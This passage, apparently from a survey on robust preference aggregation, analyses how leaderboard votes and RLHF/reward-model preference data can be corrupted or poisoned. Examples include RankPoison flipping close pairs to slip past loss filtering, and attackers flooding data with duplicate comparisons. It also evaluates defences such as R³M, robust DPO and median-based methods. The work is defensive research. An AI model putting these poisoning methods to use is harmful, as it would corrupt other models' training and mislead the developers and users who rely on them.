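$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_u w_u\, c_u \left(\sqrt{\Delta_u^2 + (m - x_u)^2} - \Delta_u\right)$$

Here $m$ is the combined score, $x_u$ is judge $u$'s score, $w_u$ is the judge's voting right and $\Delta_u$ is the uncertainty of that score. A judge with few comparisons usually has a large $\Delta_u$, which weakens the judge's pull on $m$. If $m$ is one unit from the judge's score, the judge pulls with full force when $\Delta_u = 0$ and with 32% of that force when $\Delta_u = 3$.

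The factor $c_u$ shifts Solidago's target from the median of the judges' scores to the 20th percentile, to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over those that half the judges love and half dislike. $c_u$ is 1 for judges whose scores are below $m$ and ¼ for those above. The formula printed in *Solidago* has these values the other way round, which would select the 80th percentile and contradict the paper's stated purpose.

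A judge with a full voting right of 1 can change a combined score by at most $L$, which Tournesol sets to 0.1. On the displayed scale from −100 to 100, that is about 10 points near the middle. But using the 20th percentile makes it much easier to lower a video's score than to raise it. If we ignore the pull towards zero, just over 25 dishonest judges can overrule 100 honest ones to lower a score, while raising it to the level they want takes about 400.

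Voting rights depend on trust. *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that introduced the platform, describes using trusted email domains to stop people from opening many accounts. Solidago also lets trusted users vouch for others, but one user's vouches together can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system.

Solidago gives untrusted accounts some extra weight, but limits the total on each video to 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. If 30 fully trusted users and 1,000 fake accounts judge a video, the fake accounts have a total weight of 5, or 0.005 each. They could still lower the combined score by up to 0.5, which is about 45 points on the displayed scale if the score started at zero. Adding another 1,000 fake accounts would not increase that limit.

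Hoang and colleagues report that several active users thought the new system interpreted their judgements better, but this is weak evidence about its resistance to attack. In their simulations, a smaller $L$ protected the scores better when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger $L$ was more accurate when most were honest.

### What corrupted comparisons leave recoverable

Limiting each judge's influence keeps an attack from moving scores too far. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies when the damage can be undone completely. In its model, an adversary who knows the true scores and all the honest results can delete some pairs from the comparison graph, add others and replace any pair's results.

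If every uncorrupted pair is compared honestly an unlimited number of times, the true scores can be recovered under one condition, which is both necessary and sufficient. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, more than half of the compared pairs with one item in each group must be uncorrupted.

Their example shows why the links between groups matter. Five items have strengths in the ratio 7:14:14:14:21, where an item's strength is $e$ raised to its score. The adversary falsifies only the three pairs that link the first two items to the rest. The ratio then appears to be 14:28:8:8:12, so the first two items gain 218 Elo points on the others. The altered data fit these false scores perfectly, so no check of the fit would reveal the fraud.

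In a randomly connected graph with enough links, the scores can be recovered if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's pairs, but recovery can fail above that level. If the items are split into two equal groups, about half of each item's pairs cross between the groups. Corrupting half of those, or about a quarter of the item's total, leaves no uncorrupted majority among them.

Checking every division would take far too long, so Agarwal and colleagues also give a practical algorithm that looks for inconsistent cycles. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 4 to 1. If A and C turn out level, at least one of the three results is wrong. The algorithm removes the pairs that best explain such inconsistencies and fits the scores to the rest.

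The proven guarantee for this algorithm is much weaker than a quarter. With $n$ items that are each compared with about $d$ others, the share of corrupted pairs per item can be at most

$$\frac{\ln d}{125 \ln n}$$

If 300 models have all been compared with each other, the guarantee covers a corruption rate of 0.8%, or two corrupted pairs per model. If each has been compared with only 20 others, it covers 0.4%, which is less than one pair per model. In tests on simulated data and two real sets of rankings, the algorithm stayed accurate at corruption rates well above the guarantee. Errors from the standard methods grew steadily as corruption increased.

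Agarwal and colleagues built their own comparison graphs for the tests on real data. They rejected two other real data sets because corrupting a single pair was enough to break the recovery condition. Having many judgements doesn't help if only one or two pairs link parts of the graph.

The theory also fits leaderboard rigging poorly. A vote rigger can slightly corrupt most of the target's pairs by adding one or two votes to each. That is more than the quarter of pairs the theory allows to be corrupted, yet the filter may miss it because it is designed to detect large deviations. The filter might also remove good data, because honest votes can produce inconsistent cycles when tastes or prompts vary.

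*Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, by Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, uses a different model, in which the corruption comes from voters. Some voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the others are "Byzantine", a computing term for participants who may behave in any way. The paper's robust versions of Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, need the number of voters per pair to grow with the logarithm of the number of items, whereas the ordinary method needs only a constant number when everyone is honest.

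### Harmonic weighting against added competitors

Fleisig and colleagues propose a rule to limit the influence of copied competitors, drawing on voting in two Pacific island states. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses a harmonic version that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on.

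Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so the proposed rule uses one ranking for everyone. It sorts the models by how many others they beat head to head, then multiplies each win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank $r$:

$$w_r = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary fit, and $\beta = 1$ gives fully harmonic weights. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their test of added copies at five values of $\beta$. The last column shows how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order under the new weights before anyone adds copies. These counts are calculated from the Kendall's $\tau$ that Fleisig and colleagues report.

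| $\beta$ | Largest gain (places) | Mean gain (places) | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | none |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer $\beta = 0.75$, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly increases the mean gain. $\beta = 0.5$ looks at least as good, because it reduces both gains and reverses only about half as many pairs.

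The rule also distorts the scores in a way the table doesn't show. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, multiplying each model's wins by $w_r$ adds $\ln w_r$ to its score. At $\beta = 0.75$, the second-ranked model loses 82 Elo points relative to the first, even if they have split their games evenly. A gap of 82 points would normally mean the first model wins 62% of its games against the second.

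Widening the gaps at the top makes it harder for models to overtake the leaders, but it also makes it possible to manipulate scores by changing the head-to-head ranking. If two nearly equal models swap first and second place in that ranking, the gap between their scores changes by 164 points. Copies can also push a rival down the ranking. If ten copies move it from 7th to 17th place, it loses another 34 points relative to a target model whose place has not changed. These effects may help explain why the mean gain did not fall.

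Harmonic weighting doesn't limit any voter's influence. In Nauru, the weights come from each voter's own ballot, whereas harmonic weighting uses everyone's votes to determine one set of weights. Fleisig and colleagues tried a closer equivalent that ranks the models separately for groups of voters, but using more groups made the rankings less stable because each group had fewer votes. They have not tested how harmonic weighting affects vote rigging or selected prompts.

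### Smoothing over similar answers

Their other proposal, kernel-smoothed Bradley-Terry, is meant to give clustered comparisons diminishing returns. They describe it mathematically but report no experiments. A function $K(x, z)$ measures how similar two answers are, taking their prompts into account. The score of an answer $x$ is then a sum over every answer $z$ in the data, including repeats:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \sum_z e^{\theta_{m(z)}} K(x, z)$$

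Here $\theta_{m(z)}$ is the score of the model that wrote $z$. The predicted chance that $x$ beats $y$ is $\tilde{s}(x)/[\tilde{s}(x) + \tilde{s}(y)]$. Fleisig and colleagues expect duplicates to raise the scores of both answers in a comparison, which should reduce the benefit of adding more duplicates.

To see how much this helps, suppose the data contain only one comparison, copied $n$ times, in which model A's answer beats model B's. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself and $k$ to the other. Then

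$$\tilde{s}(a) = n\,(e^{\theta_A} + k e^{\theta_B}), \qquad \tilde{s}(b) = n\,(k e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B})$$

The number of copies cancels in the predicted probability. But the log-loss still contains $n$ identical terms, so the total pull on the scores remains proportional to $n$. If $p$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A wins, smoothing multiplies the pull by

$$\frac{(1-k)\,p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

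This factor is $(1-k)/(1+k)$ when the models are equal and approaches $1-k$ as A's lead grows. It reduces the pull of each copy but doesn't depend on how many there are. Without a penalty, A's lead is still infinite. With a squared penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the lead in Elo points is:

| Copies | No smoothing | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 54 | 9 |
| 100 | 680 | 581 | 356 |
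| 1,000 | 1,010 | 911 | 677 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 copies adds between 320 and 330 points in every column. The diminishing returns therefore come from the penalty, as in an ordinary fit. Smoothing acts like a fixed deduction, which an attacker can offset by adding more copies.

In a larger data set, duplicates might weaken the effect of honest votes. Suppose four models have equal scores, and any two different answers have a similarity of 0.5. An honest voter prefers model C's answer to model D's. If this is the only vote, it pulls C's score up with a force of 0.17. If someone adds 100 copies of a comparison between models A and B, the copied answers dominate the sums for both C and D, and the force falls to 0.0025. Flooding one subject with similar prompts could therefore leave honest votes on that subject with almost no effect. Counting each distinct answer once in the sum would prevent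 this when the copies are exact, but not when an attacker varies the wording.

### What the protection costs

Limiting each judge's influence discards information if the most active judges are as reliable as everyone else. Suppose 90 judges compare A and B ten times each, and another ten compare them 1,000 times each. The table gives the standard error of A's lead over B in Elo points when the two items are equal on average. In the last column, the chance of choosing A varies from judge to judge, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

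| Weighting | All judges have the same taste | Tastes vary |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 3.3 | 20 |
| No judge counts for more than 50 comparisons | 7.5 | 12 |
| Every judge has the same total weight | 10 | 12 |

Equal weighting triples the error if tastes are identical. If tastes vary, pooling is the least accurate method, because the result mostly reflects the tastes of ten people. The cap is close to the best choice for varied tastes and loses less precision than equal weighting when tastes are identical. An operator can therefore have good statistical reasons to use a cap even without attackers.

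A cap also reduces the influence of well-informed contributors. An expert who checks 1,000 pairs carefully counts for no more than someone who clicks through 50. A higher cap for proven experts would restore some of their influence, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and the experts' accounts become more valuable to an attacker.

Taking the median can discard a minority's much stronger preferences. Suppose 70 judges put A ahead of B by 50 points and 30 put it behind by 400. The mean puts A 85 points behind, while the median puts it 50 ahead. Tournesol's 20th percentile would put A 400 behind, which protects the minority but also lets a small hostile group block a popular video.

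Solidago halves the weight of private judgements because outsiders can't audit them. People who have reason to fear retaliation, such as employees judging a video about their employer, therefore have to choose between judging publicly and having their judgements count for half as much.

Precise rankings are also vulnerable, since attackers often target items that are already close. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* considers bucket rankings, in which such items can share a place. Small changes then matter less, but a ranking with ties is less useful to a company that wants to advertise first place.

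Every per-judge limit depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. In the opening example, a cap of 50 comparisons reduces one judge's effect from 529 points to 17. If that judge opens 200 accounts and submits 50 comparisons from each, all 10,000 wins count again and A's lead returns to 529 points.

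## Training reward models on preferences that may be corrupted

Taking a median over judges requires several people to score the same item, but most responses used to train reward models appear in one comparison, judged by one person. Many data sets also don't record who made each judgement. In the Reddit data that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, the preferences come from accumulated upvotes and downvotes, so each label already combines votes from an unknown number of unidentified people.

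Most defences therefore work on single comparisons, either by looking for labels that seem wrong or by changing the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. How well this works depends on where the wrong labels come from. Random mistakes, like careless votes on a leaderboard, shrink the gaps between scores but usually don't change their order. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and 40% of the labels are then reversed at random, A still wins 55% of the recorded comparisons. An attacker can instead choose to reverse just the labels that keep one response's score low. Wu and colleagues raised a chatbot answer from the lowest score to the highest by reversing only 0.3% of the labels. A method that copes with 40% random mistakes may therefore fail when an attacker picks a much smaller share of labels to reverse.

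### Removing surprising comparisons

Loss-based filtering trains a reward model on all the data, discards the comparisons with the highest loss and trains again. A comparison has a high loss if the model scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. The method assumes that false labels mostly contradict what the model has learned from correct ones.

Wang and colleagues designed RankPoison, an attack that reversed 5% of the safety labels to make a model's answers longer. They tried to counter it by removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss.

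| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.41% |
| Poisoned | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 76.8 | 65.31% | 11.96% |

Filtering reversed about 39% of the increase in length, but the share of harmful answers rose further. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons returned to its clean level of 69.9%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the defence worked.

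RankPoison reverses labels only in the quarter of the data where a clean reward model gives the two responses the most similar scores, which helps to explain why so many reversed labels got past the filter. Reversing a label changes its loss by exactly the gap between the scores. If the gap is 0.1, the loss rises only from 0.64 to 0.74. An honest label that prefers a response the model scores 2 units lower has a loss of 2.13, so the filter removes it first. There are many honest labels like this, because even the clean reward model ranks about 30% of test comparisons wrongly.

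Wang and colleagues restricted the attack to close pairs to protect the model's safety training, not to evade a filter. Without this restriction, the attack lengthened answers more, to an average of 116 tokens, but 16.67% of answers were harmful. A filter may therefore limit attackers by forcing them to avoid obvious contradictions, even if it catches few of the labels they reverse. Attackers don't need the developer's reward model to find close pairs, since a separate public model for rating harmfulness worked about as well.

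Wu and colleagues let the filter remove one and a half times as many comparisons as the attacker had reversed, although a real developer would not know how many that was. The filter still had no significant effect on the chatbot attack, probably because the reversed labels involved nearly identical texts, reinforced each other and no longer had a high loss by the end of training.

Filtering can also make a model worse when nobody has attacked the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used filtering as a baseline for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 57.7% to 62.6% on a summarisation task, but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% on a dialogue task. It also doubled the compute needed for training.

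### Tests of other detection methods

Wu and colleagues tested three other defences, all developed for ordinary classification:

- Spectral detection removes comparisons whose numerical representations stand out from the rest.
- Meta-Sift also tries to identify and remove poisoned examples, but needs so many rounds of training that the team left it out of the chatbot experiment.
- ALIBI uses differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record, and then applies a statistical correction.

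ALIBI was the most effective defence. On product reviews with 10% of the labels reversed, it cut the success rate of attacks that promote a product from 100% to about 60%, and of attacks that demote one to about 40%. It helped with two of the three simulated robots. In the chatbot experiment it failed completely, because limiting the influence of one label does little against roughly 90 labels that all push in the same direction.

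Spectral detection was mostly ineffective. Reversing a label leaves both texts unchanged, so a detector that looks for unusual text has almost nothing to find. Inserted comparisons contain new text, but Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write theirs to resemble the original preferred answers. They call detection ineffective because the two sets of answers are so similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than a detector failing in a test would be.

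These researchers did not design their attacks to defeat a particular defence. Attackers who know which defence they face should do better, but no evaluation published in 2026 appears to test these defences against such attackers on current models.

### Correcting for a known rate of random mistakes

Suppose every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being recorded the wrong way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how to remove the resulting bias if $\varepsilon$ is known. Let $L$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $L'$ the loss if the label were reversed. The corrected loss is

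$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random mistakes, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds $\varepsilon L'$ where the correction subtracts it. This prevents extreme scores but moves the estimate further from the truth. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, A wins 70% of the recorded comparisons. With many comparisons of this pair, the losses give:

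| Loss | Fitted chance that A wins | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 147 |
| Label smoothing | 66% | 115 |
| Corrected | 75% | 191 |

The correction makes the estimates noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model, the bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times when 40% are.

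In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them reversed at random. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. Training a separate reward model instead gave 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. The task was easy because the data included only pairs whose true rewards clearly differed.

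Correcting for random mistakes can make matters worse when an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt, because the correction amplifies whatever majority the labels show. Suppose people are indifferent to whether an answer mentions a brand, but an attacker's labels make answers that mention it win 60% of the time. An ordinary fit gives those answers a lead of 70 Elo points. A correction that assumes 10% of labels are random mistakes raises the lead to 89, and one that assumes 30% raises it to 191.

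Repetition also regains much of its effect, because the corrected loss adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every comparison's pull on the scores, however probable the result already is under the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a squared penalty of $\lambda = 1$, a hundred unopposed wins give a lead of 25 units instead of the 3.9 under the uncorrected loss, and a thousand give 250 instead of 5.8. In honest data, the random mistakes that the correction assumes would supply some losses to limit the lead, but an attacker's copies include no losses.

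Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates push harder in the wrong direction when a pair's label is reversed. They argue that this is acceptable because fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the updates are better on average. That argument holds when errors are spread evenly across subjects, but an attacker can make most of the labels about one subject false while keeping the overall error rate below 1%.

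### A correction for each comparison

Bukharin and colleagues don't assume a fixed error rate. Their method, R³M, gives each comparison its own correction $\delta_i$, which can explain away a surprising label so that the reward model doesn't have to fit it. If $d_i$ is the preferred response's lead in reward, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\ln\left(1 + e^{-(d_i + \delta_i)}\right) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\right]$$

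The penalty on the corrections keeps most of them at zero, which reflects the assumption that only a small part of the data is corrupted. For a given reward model, the best correction has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - d_i,\; 0\right\}$$

Substituting this into the loss shows that the method caps each comparison's influence on the rewards at $\lambda$, whereas the ordinary loss allows an influence of up to 1.

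| $\lambda$ | A correction applies if the preferred response leads by less than | Largest pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 units | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −1.39 units | 0.8 |

This resembles the Huber loss and caps the pull of each comparison rather than each judge, so an attacker who adds a thousand false comparisons can still exert a thousand times the capped pull. The cap also treats sincere disagreement as error. If people split 60–40 between two responses and $\lambda = 0.5$, the fitted chance that the more popular response wins is 67%, because the cap reduces the minority's pull more than the majority's.

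#### The theorem

Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound for a finite table of rewards. With $n$ comparisons, of which $s$ are corrupted, and $m$ rewards to estimate, the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s + m}{n}$$

When $s$ is no larger than $m$, corruption doesn't change how quickly the error shrinks as data accumulate. But if 1% of the comparisons are corrupted however large the data set becomes, $s/n$ stays at 0.01, so the bound never reaches zero.

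The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty so high that every correction is zero, because increasing a correction by one unit adds one unit of penalty and always reduces the loss by less than one unit. The bound therefore applies equally to an ordinary fit with bounded rewards. The experiments use weaker penalties, so their corrections take effect.

#### The experiments

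In one test, which comes fairly close to deliberate corruption, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots after reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. The table shows the robots' performance, scaled so that training on the true reward scores 1. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary loss first, then for R³M.

| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
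|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.15, 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.08, 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine settings, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and neither method worked well when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reversing the clearest pairs also creates the most surprising labels, which R³M can discount most easily. RankPoison chooses close pairs, and R³M has not been tested against that kind of attack.

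With Llama-2 7B and unaltered human labels, R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summarisation, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model. Each rate comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so gains of four points are encouraging but not conclusive. The method applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the others. In further tests on both tasks, R³M also beat DPO after the team reversed labels at random.

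### Guarantees against an adversary who chooses the pairs

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2024) assumes that an adversary can corrupt any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons by reversing labels or altering the features of the responses. The method estimates a set of plausible reward functions rather than one, then looks for the policy (the rule by which the trained model chooses its responses) that does best under the least favourable reward function in the set.

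Suppose the data are consistent with a reward between 2 and 2.4 for policy X, and between 1 and 5 for policy Y. An ordinary learner that takes the middle of each range picks Y, while a pessimistic learner that takes the bottom of each range picks X. Pessimism helps against attacks that promote a rarely judged response, because a few false comparisons can raise its estimated reward but can't remove the uncertainty about it. It is less effective against attacks that lower the reward of a good response, since pessimism also counts against that response.

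Collecting more data cannot remove all the uncertainty, whatever the method. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and an attacker may have reversed up to 5% of the labels, A's win rate without the attack could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, a lead of 0 to 70 Elo points. An attacker who concentrates on one response can do far more damage. If that response appears in less than 5% of the comparisons, every label on it could be false. Mandal's guarantees therefore depend on how well the data cover the possible policies. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, which can write endless responses that nobody has compared.

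A developer can also ask how much corruption a data set could withstand. Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the number of reversed labels can serve as a certificate. If the bound is 200 for some harmful policy, no attack with fewer reversals can make training produce exactly that policy. The certificate applies only to a simplified form of DPO and covers one target policy at a time, while an attacker may be satisfied with any of thousands of similar policies.

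### Labellers who want to steer the result

A labeller may misreport preferences to bring a model closer to their own taste, even with no wish to sabotage it. Wang and colleagues note that even professional annotators can have this incentive. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which they cite, any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, other than a dictatorship, sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot.

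A method for combining labellers' reports is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Suppose three labellers would like a model's formality to be 0, 0.2 and 1, and the developer uses the mean of their reports. Honest reports give 0.4, but the third labeller can raise the result to their preferred value of 1 by reporting 2.8. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 0.2, and the third labeller can't change it by exaggerating.

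Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods are not strategyproof, including some designed to represent diverse preferences. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the trained policy arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method must sometimes produce a policy that gives the labellers only $1/k$ of the total benefit they would get from the best one.

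Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward function to each labeller's comparisons by maximum likelihood, takes medians across labellers, and then chooses a policy cautiously, as Mandal's method does. It is only approximately strategyproof, but in return its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided the data cover the relevant policies well enough.

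To use medians, the developer has to know who made each judgement, and each person has to make enough judgements for a separate fit. Most preference data again fail to meet these requirements. A small team of paid annotators could meet both, but occasional ratings from chatbot users could not. The method also assumes that labellers act separately, so one person with many accounts could still move the median.

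### Preparing the data

Developers can reduce some of these risks before training by capping the number of pairs each person judges. In the safety data set that Wu and colleagues used, only 70 annotators judged about 330,000 pairs, or 4,700 each on average. Four dishonest annotators would therefore control nearly 6% of the labels. If the developer hired 330 people and capped each at 1,000 pairs, four dishonest annotators would control 1.2%.

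Assigning pairs to annotators at random also helps. In the attack that succeeded with 0.3% of the labels, the attacker could pick them from the whole data set. A dishonest annotator who receives a random 1.4% of the pairs controls only about 1.4% of the comparisons that matter for any target.

Wu and colleagues also recommend collecting several judgements on each pair and taking the majority. If four of 70 annotators are dishonest and the honest ones always agree, the share of pairs with a false result falls from 5.7% with one judgement to 0.7% with three and 0.07% with five. But honest annotators often disagree. If 70% of them prefer A, three honest judgements produce a majority for B 22% of the time. If one of the three is instead a dishonest vote for B, this rises to 51%. Collecting three judgements per pair also triples the cost, and recording only the majority loses the difference between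 a 2–1 split and a unanimous result.

A developer can target repetition by keeping only one copy of each comparison. An attacker who relied on repetition, as in the simplest attack that Nika and colleagues analyse, would then have to write many different pairs with the same effect, which is easy with a language model. Removing duplicates would not catch reversed labels on pairs that each appear once. It also needs annotator identities to work properly, since two identical rows may be copies or the judgements of two people who independently agreed.

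None of the poisoning experiments tested deduplication as a defence. Searching for near-duplicates might catch some of the pairs that Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted, because the poisoned answers closely resemble the original answers to the same prompts. But honest answers to the same prompt can also be very similar, so the search would need to be tested for false alarms.

In the same experiments, the attack succeeded every time more than 5.3% of the language model's samples mentioned the target in the intended way before the model was trained on the reward. A developer could therefore count the names of companies and political groups in samples taken before that stage and investigate any that appear unusually often. This takes little effort, but it can only reveal targets that somebody thought to look for.
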